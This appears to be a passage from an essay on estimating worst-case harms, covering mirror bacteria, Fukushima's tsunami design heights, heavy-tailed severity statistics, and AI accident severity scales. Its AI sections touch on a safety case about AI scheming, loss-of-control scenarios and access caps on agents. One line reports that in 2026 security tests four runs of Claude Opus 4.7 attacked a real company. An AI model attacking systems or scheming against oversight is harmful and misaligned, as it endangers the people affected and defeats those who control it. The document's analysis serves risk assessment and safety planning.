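The most serious recent warning of this kind concerns mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many biological molecules could come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known organisms use the same form. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite one. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such an organism might escape many of the defences of people, animals and plants, because those defences recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. One of them, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell. The group recommended that nobody create one without compelling evidence that it would be safe, and in 2025 UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee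 recommended a precautionary moratorium.

Some scientists consider the warning about mirror bacteria premature and worry that restrictions will spread to mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as medicines. The group that issued the warning did not want to stop work on those molecules, and it thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that building even ordinary life from nonliving chemicals remains very difficult after seventy years of trying.

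A separate objection is that a mirror bacterium would grow poorly, because much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness. That would slow it, but the size of a population depends on deaths as well as births. If b is the rate at which cells divide and d the rate at which they die, the number of cells N changes as

dN/dt = (b − d)N.

Viruses and predators keep d close to b for most wild bacteria. Suppose an ordinary bacterium divides once a day and a mirror bacterium divides a tenth as often, so that its b is 0.1 per day. If the mirror bacterium had so few enemies that its d was 0.01 per day, its population would still double about every eight days.

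Nobody has measured b or d, and their values might make the bacteria harmless. But if b exceeded d in the wild, the bacteria would keep multiplying and doing harm even after people stopped making them, whereas the harm from CFCs eventually ends once production stops.

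## The Fukushima tsunami: how worst cases are estimated and exceeded

The engineers who planned the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station, on Japan's Pacific coast, had a few hundred years of tsunami records and still set their worst case far too low. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake sent a tsunami over the site. The water knocked out most of the emergency power, and three reactors lost their cooling and melted down. By contrast, any estimate of the harm a mirror bacterium could do has to come from theory, because nobody has ever observed one.

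Most of the deaths that day were unrelated to the reactors. *Tohoku earthquake* (Kagan and Jackson, 2011) attributes nearly 20,000 deaths and more than $300 billion in damage to the earthquake and tsunami. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported no early radiation injuries among workers or the public, and cited a United Nations committee's view that the accident's most important health effects were on mental and social well-being. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

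### The design height, from 3 metres to 15.7

The IAEA's technical report, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), traces how the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), estimated how high a tsunami could reach. In 1960 a tsunami from an earthquake in Chile crossed the Pacific and raised the water at Onahama, a port 50 kilometres south of the site, to 3.1 metres above the local reference level. TEPCO adopted that height for the plant's design in 1966. It put the seawater pumps at 4 metres and the main buildings of Units 1 to 4 at 10 metres, which was low enough to make cooling water cheaper to pump.

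In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method that simulates many possible tsunamis and takes the highest. TEPCO ran 145 simulations and got a maximum of 5.7 metres. Newer data on the seabed and tides raised this to 6.1 metres in 2009, and TEPCO raised its pumps to match. But the method's list of earthquake sources left out the part of the Japan Trench directly off Fukushima, because nobody had a record of a large earthquake there.

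In 2002 a government body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, published its opinion that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could strike anywhere along the trench. In 2008 TEPCO took a model of the magnitude 8.3 earthquake of 1896, which had raised a 38-metre tsunami further north, and moved it to the waters off Fukushima. The company describes this calculation as part of an internal investigation into how to handle the 2002 opinion.

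| Year | Basis | Height |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Tide level at Onahama in 1960 | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | Civil engineers' standard method | 5.7 m |
| 2008 | Trial with the 1896 earthquake moved south | up to 9.3 m at the pumps of Units 1–4, 15.7 m at the site's southern end |
| 2008–09 | Trial with a model of the tsunami of 869 | 8.7–9.2 m |
| 2009 | Standard method with newer data | 6.1 m |
| 2011 | Actual tsunami | 13.1 m, with flooding up to 15.5 m |

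TEPCO's trial calculation predicted that water would reach 15.7 metres on land. This should be compared with the 15.5 metres of flooding in 2011, not with the 14 or 15 metres often quoted. At the pumps for Units 1 to 4, the calculation gave at most 9.3 metres, well below the actual tsunami height of 13.1 metres. The match on land was partly luck. The real earthquake released more than ten times as much energy as the one in the calculation, and waves from different parts of the fault happened to reach the plant at almost the same time.

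The trial still showed that the main buildings could flood. TEPCO asked the civil engineers to review their earthquake sources and set up a working group in August 2010, but it built no interim protection. An independent commission of Japan's parliament called the accident "profoundly man-made" and concluded that it "could and should have been foreseen and prevented", according to International Business Times' *Fukushima Tsunami Nuclear Disaster Man-Made, Investigation Finds*.

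That verdict is fair about the missing protection, but a disaster council in the prime minister's Cabinet Office, like TEPCO, decided not to assume a large earthquake off Fukushima. The council made that decision in 2007. The nuclear regulator knew of TEPCO's higher estimates under the standard method but never formally reviewed them.

A few extra metres of water did so much damage because flooding has what engineers call a cliff edge, a point past which a small increase causes far more damage. Floodwater does no harm until it reaches a doorway, and then a slight further rise can disable everything in the basement. The shaking in 2011 also exceeded the plant's design values in places, but the buildings had large margins and withstood it.

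### Why magnitude 9 seemed out of the question

The official hazard map gave a maximum of about magnitude 7.7 for the area, and most other published estimates that Kagan and Jackson list fall between 7 and 8.5. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so the magnitude 9 earthquake of 2011 released nearly 90 times as much energy as one of magnitude 7.7 would have. Many seismologists had divided the fault into segments and assumed that each would break separately, in an earthquake like those it had produced before, but this time several broke together.

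A short record makes this assumption look safer than it is. Suppose the record covers n years, and large earthquakes occur at random at a steady rate. The chance that the next m years bring one larger than any in the record is then

m / (n + m).

If records cover 400 years and a plant runs for 40, the chance of an event during the plant's life that is larger than any on record is 40/440, or about 9%. A safety standard based on events expected once in 10,000 years would accept a chance of about 0.4% over the same period. A section of trench with no large earthquakes on record may still produce one. Kagan and Jackson estimate that a magnitude 9 earthquake strikes the Tohoku area about once in 350 years on average. At that rate, about a third of all 400-year periods would contain none.

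Geologists had mapped older evidence, sand that the Jogan tsunami of 869 carried far inland north of Fukushima. In 2008 one team proposed that a magnitude 8.4 earthquake had caused the tsunami, stretching from off Fukushima to off Miyagi, the prefecture to the north. TEPCO dug five boreholes near its two Fukushima plants and found tsunami deposits in the two northern holes but not in the three southern ones. It called for more research because the results did not fit the proposed earthquake model well.

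The deposits showed that a great tsunami had struck this coast, but they were not clear evidence of a magnitude 9 earthquake. Sand shows only the minimum distance a wave travelled inland, because water can keep flowing after it drops the sand. A model fitted to the deposits may therefore underestimate the tsunami. When TEPCO tried this model, the simulated tsunami flooded the pumps but not the main buildings. Even that tsunami would have required more protection than the plant had.

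The IAEA argues that engineers should have filled the gap in the local record with evidence from similar places elsewhere. Chile had a magnitude 9.5 earthquake in 1960, and Alaska had a magnitude 9.2 earthquake in 1964. Both happened at the edge of the Pacific where one plate slides under another, as also happens off Japan. TEPCO had based its first design tsunami height on the Chilean tsunami, but it treated that earthquake as a source of distant waves and did not consider that a similar one might happen off Japan.

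Kagan and Jackson preferred a method that relies less on past earthquakes. Instruments can measure how fast two plates approach each other, and in the long run earthquakes must account for the part of this motion that does not happen by gradual creep. Small and medium earthquakes are too weak to account for all of it, so the largest ones must be big enough to make up the difference. For all the main trenches where plates converge, this means magnitudes of 9.0 to 9.7.

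The estimated maximum magnitude is sensitive to the method's inputs. Doubling the estimate of how much motion earthquakes must account for makes the largest earthquake about eight times bigger, which adds 0.6 to its magnitude. In 1997 the same method, with different inputs, gave a maximum of only 8.5 to 8.7. Kagan and Jackson wrote their 2011 paper after the earthquake, though a 2004 study by Bird and Kagan had already estimated a maximum of about 9.6.

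### Three kinds of ceiling

The "worst possible case" can mean the largest event on record (the record ceiling), the largest that the current model allows (the model ceiling), or the largest that physical law allows (the physical ceiling). TEPCO's 3.1 metres was a narrow record ceiling, because it used the record of only one port. The later 5.7 and 6.1 metres were model ceilings. They came from simulations, but still depended on the historical record, which determined the earthquakes that the model allowed. The plant's design height was never based on a physical ceiling.

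A rough physical ceiling for the earthquake is easy to work out. Seismologists measure an earthquake's size by its moment:

M = μ × A × s,

where μ is the stiffness of the rock, A is the area of fault that breaks and s is the average distance it slips. The Japan Trench is about 800 kilometres long, and the part of the fault that can break is perhaps 100 kilometres wide. With a stiffness of 40 billion pascals, a magnitude 10 earthquake on this trench alone would require an average slip of about 300 metres. The plates would take more than 3,000 years to build that up, and the rock would give way long before. Magnitude 9.5 would need about 55 metres, which is much harder to dismiss.

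Even a firm limit on earthquake size would not limit tsunami height, because undersea landslides and large meteorites also cause tsunamis. A limit that covered every cause would be far too high to build a wall against. But planners who know that their figure is only the highest on record, or the maximum from a model, can at least ask what would happen if a tsunami exceeded it.

### Heavy tails, and why the cap matters

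How much an error in the estimated maximum matters depends on how severity is distributed. Adult heights have a thin tail, so nobody is ten times as tall as average, and adding one person to a crowd hardly changes its average height. Severity has a heavy tail when rare events are so large that they account for most of the total.

The simplest example is a power law. Let the smallest accident have a severity of 1, and let the share of accidents more severe than x be

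P(X > x) = x^(−α).

If α is 0.5, one accident in 10 exceeds 100, and one in 100 exceeds 10,000. With α at 1 or below and no upper limit, the average is infinite, so the average of past accidents never settles, because sooner or later a new one outweighs all the others.

Real harm always has some limit. If no accident can exceed a cap H, the average (for any α other than 1) is

average = [α / (1 − α)] × [H^(1−α) − 1] / [1 − H^(−α)].

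For α = 0.5 this simplifies to √H. Raising the cap from 10⁴ to 10⁸ raises the average severity from 100 to 10,000, while the median stays at about 4. The accident record may not show which cap is right. Under the higher cap, about 1% of accidents exceed 10⁴, so there is a 37% chance that none of the first 100 does.

The cap matters much less when α is well above 1. At an α of 1.5, the average is about 3 under either cap. But several kinds of harm seem to have an α below 1. For the seismic moments of large earthquakes, α is about 0.6 to 0.67. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) cites estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from cyber incidents. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) gives figures for whole wars that correspond to an α of 0.5 to 0.7.

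Kagan and Jackson used the same mathematics in reverse. They knew from the motion of the plates how large the total had to be, so they could solve for the cap. No such total is available for most other kinds of accident.

### Cirillo and Taleb's method

The statistician Pasquale Cirillo and the risk theorist Nassim Nicholas Taleb developed a way to estimate averages for harms that look unlimited in the data but can't be. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, start by choosing a finite maximum H, such as the world's population for deaths in war, and a minimum L. They then stretch the data with the formula

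Z = L − H ln[(H − Y) / (H − L)],

where Y is the actual severity. For events far below the maximum this changes almost nothing. If H is 7.7 billion, 100 million deaths become 100.7 million. But 7 billion deaths become more than 18 billion, and as Y approaches H, Z grows without limit.

The stretched data has no maximum, so the standard statistics of extremes applies to it. Above a high threshold u, many distributions come close to

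P(Z > u + w, given Z > u) = (1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where w is the excess over the threshold, σ sets the scale, and ξ equals 1/α. After fitting ξ and σ, the two convert the curve back to real severities and calculate the average. They call it the shadow mean, because the largest events that contribute to it may not have happened yet.

In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), Cirillo and Taleb applied this method to 565 conflicts of the past 2,000 years, with death tolls scaled to today's population. Among conflicts above their threshold of 145,000 deaths, the average death toll in the data was 17.7 million, while the shadow mean was 36.9 million, about twice as high. Raising the cap from 7.2 to 9 billion people increased the shadow mean only to 40.4 million, so the exact population hardly affects the estimate, although a cap wrong by a factor of a thousand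 would change it a great deal.

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) analyzes 72 epidemics since 429 BC. Among those with more than 200,000 deaths, the average death toll was 13.9 million and the shadow mean was 20.1 million. The shadow mean seems too low by the paper's own method, because the fitted values, ξ = 1.62 and σ = 1.17 million, give about 57 million. The formula gives 20.1 million only with a smaller scale that describes all 72 events, not just those above the threshold.

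Uncertainty in the fit matters even more. Only about 25 epidemics lie above the threshold, and the standard error of ξ is 0.52. With σ unchanged, lowering ξ by one standard error gives a shadow mean of about 14 million, and raising it by one gives about 150 million. The average appears infinite because the estimated ξ exceeds 1, but the data do not firmly establish that the true value does.

Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, objected that the sizes of epidemics may not follow a power law. A log-normal curve, whose tail eventually falls faster than any power law, fitted the same data about equally well. Artificial data drawn from that curve also passed the tests that Cirillo and Taleb had used as evidence of a power law. The fitted α kept rising as Corral restricted the data to larger and larger epidemics, as it would for a log-normal. A power law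 adequately described only the 21 largest epidemics.

Corral's criticism is sound, but a cap is still needed, and the average in the data is still an underestimate. By a rough calculation, Corral's log-normal distribution gives an average of 25 million deaths per epidemic without a cap, more than half of it from epidemics that would kill more people than exist. Capped at the world's population, the average is about 11 million, still more than twice the 4.9 million in the data.

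A more basic weakness is that the method takes the cap, H, as given rather than estimating it, and assumes that the pattern of past events continues up to H. The largest epidemics in the data killed well under 200 million people, so most of the range up to H contains no observations. Taleb and Cirillo acknowledge that data from far below the cap cannot show that a cap exists.

Insurers often have better information about the largest possible loss, because a policy limit is set in writing. *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (2025) describes losses capped by the value of a building or by a policy limit, and a statistical test for whether such a cap is visible in the claims. The test is useful only where some losses have come near the cap.

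### Estimates of severity for AI accidents

Work from 2025 and 2026 on the severity of AI accidents mostly defines how bad an event must be to count as severe or catastrophic, and few of these definitions include an estimate of the worst case. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI's threshold for severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects around 10% of the world's population.

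Outside reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, found that the company had not defined severe harm. They wrote their own definition after looking at New York's RAISE Act and a British government scale, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

The largest survey is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds, and could see each other's reasons and revise their ratings. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments add no new safeguards. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

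| Source | Label | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | Catastrophic | over 50 dead or severely injured | over $1 billion |
| DeepMind reviewers | Severe | over 100 dead, or thousands of casualties | over $1 billion |
| OpenAI | Severe | thousands dead or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic | over 1 million dead | over $100 billion |
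| *The AI Risk Spectrum* | Catastrophic | about 10% of humanity affected | – |

These thresholds can't all describe the same level of harm. The 2011 earthquake and tsunami would count as catastrophic on the scale of Saeri and colleagues because of their cost, but they killed only about a fiftieth as many people as the scale's death threshold. The top class also has no upper limit, so an event that kills a million people gets the same rating as one that kills everybody. If the distribution of harm has a heavy tail, most of the expected harm comes from the largest events, which the scale doesn't distinguish from smaller ones in the same class.

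The percentages also need careful interpretation. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The risks overlap, so 85% is too high. Some of them, such as unemployment and deliberate cyberattacks, are not accidents. Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies.

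*AI Harmonics* (2025) ranks harms by severity without assigning them amounts. The ranking can help people decide which harms to address first, but they can't calculate an average or a cap from it.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to discussing caps. It rates 12 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system by severity and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). It uses economic impact as a proxy for both, on arbitrary scales from 0 to 100. Its classes range from deviations that are easy to contain, through great but containable damage, to human extinction. It does not estimate how likely any scenario is.

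For prevention, Stix and colleagues focus on where a system works, what it can reach and what it has permission to do. Limits on this access apply whether or not anyone understands the system's motives. The DeepMind reviewers looked for similar facts and found that the safety case did not specify which tools and internal systems the model could use, or how many copies of it would run.

These factors can be combined into a simple cap. Suppose a company uses n copies of an agent to make payments. Each copy makes r payments an hour of at most h dollars, and somebody notices a fault and stops them after t hours. If the accounts hold V dollars in total, the direct loss is at most

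the smaller of V and n × r × h × t.

The second figure is $10 million if 1,000 copies each make 10 payments an hour, each payment is limited to $500, and people take two hours to react. If the copies work ten times as fast, the figure rises to $100 million unless people also react faster. Any payments that the bank can reliably reverse reduce the total.

The number of copies matters most when they make the same mistake. Suppose each of 1,000 copies has a 1% chance of making a $10,000 mistake. If the mistakes are independent, about ten copies will make one, and the total loss will be around $100,000 and rarely above $200,000. If all the copies share one flaw that has a 1% chance of appearing, the average loss is still $100,000, but once in a hundred times they all fail together and the loss is $10 million. Copies of one model have the same training, so they can share flaws. In the 2026 security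 tests, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company.

The formula covers only what the agents do directly. A false payment might start a run on a bank, and the cap would then have to include whatever the run could destroy. The inputs can also be wrong. For those security tests, the testers would have entered zero for outside systems.

### Where to stop, and what experience leaves out

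A planner could object that worst-case reasoning has no natural stopping point. If TEPCO had built for 15.7 metres, someone could have asked about the 38 metres recorded further north, and then about a meteorite. Money spent on higher walls can't be spent on anything else. Planners usually stop at an agreed rarity, such as once in 10,000 years, but people chose that number, and someone still has to estimate how high a wave that rare would be. In 2006 TEPCO tried a new statistical method that put the frequency of waves above 10 metres at between once in 100,000 and once in a million years, though the company did not treat this as the true frequency. Most of the danger lay in the chance that the estimate was wrong, as with the safety arguments for colliders.

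The objection is strongest against measures such as sea walls, whose cost rises with the assumed wave height. It is weaker against measures that work for almost any height, such as a spare generator on a hill behind the plant, which is about as useful after a 20-metre wave as after a 12-metre one. Modest steps can also be enough. At the Tokai Daini plant, further south, the owner raised the wall around the emergency pumps after the estimated tsunami height rose from 4.9 to 5.7 metres, and the 2011 tsunami reached 5.4 metres there.

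The opposite complaint is that caps based on experience fail when the mechanism is new, because we can learn little about it from accidents that didn't involve it. Fukushima was a mild case, because great earthquakes had already happened on similar faults in Chile and Alaska. Nobody in 1930 could have looked up a comparable case for CFCs, and the record of accidents with capable AI agents covers only a few years.

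Physical ceilings are more reliable, but they can limit the wrong quantity. Freitas's bound limits how fast machines could convert the biosphere, but a microbe could kill everyone without approaching that rate. Physical ceilings are also usually very high. For a power law with an exponent of 0.5, raising the cap from 10,000 to the world's population of about 8 billion raises the average almost 900-fold. A planner who used such high caps for every hazard could no longer tell which ones deserved attention.

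An artificial limit can be much lower than the physical one and still hold against mistakes nobody has thought of. If a bank won't let an agent send more than $1,000 a day from an account, the limit holds no matter why the agent tries to send more. But someone other than the agent has to enforce the limit, and someone has to test it before relying on it.
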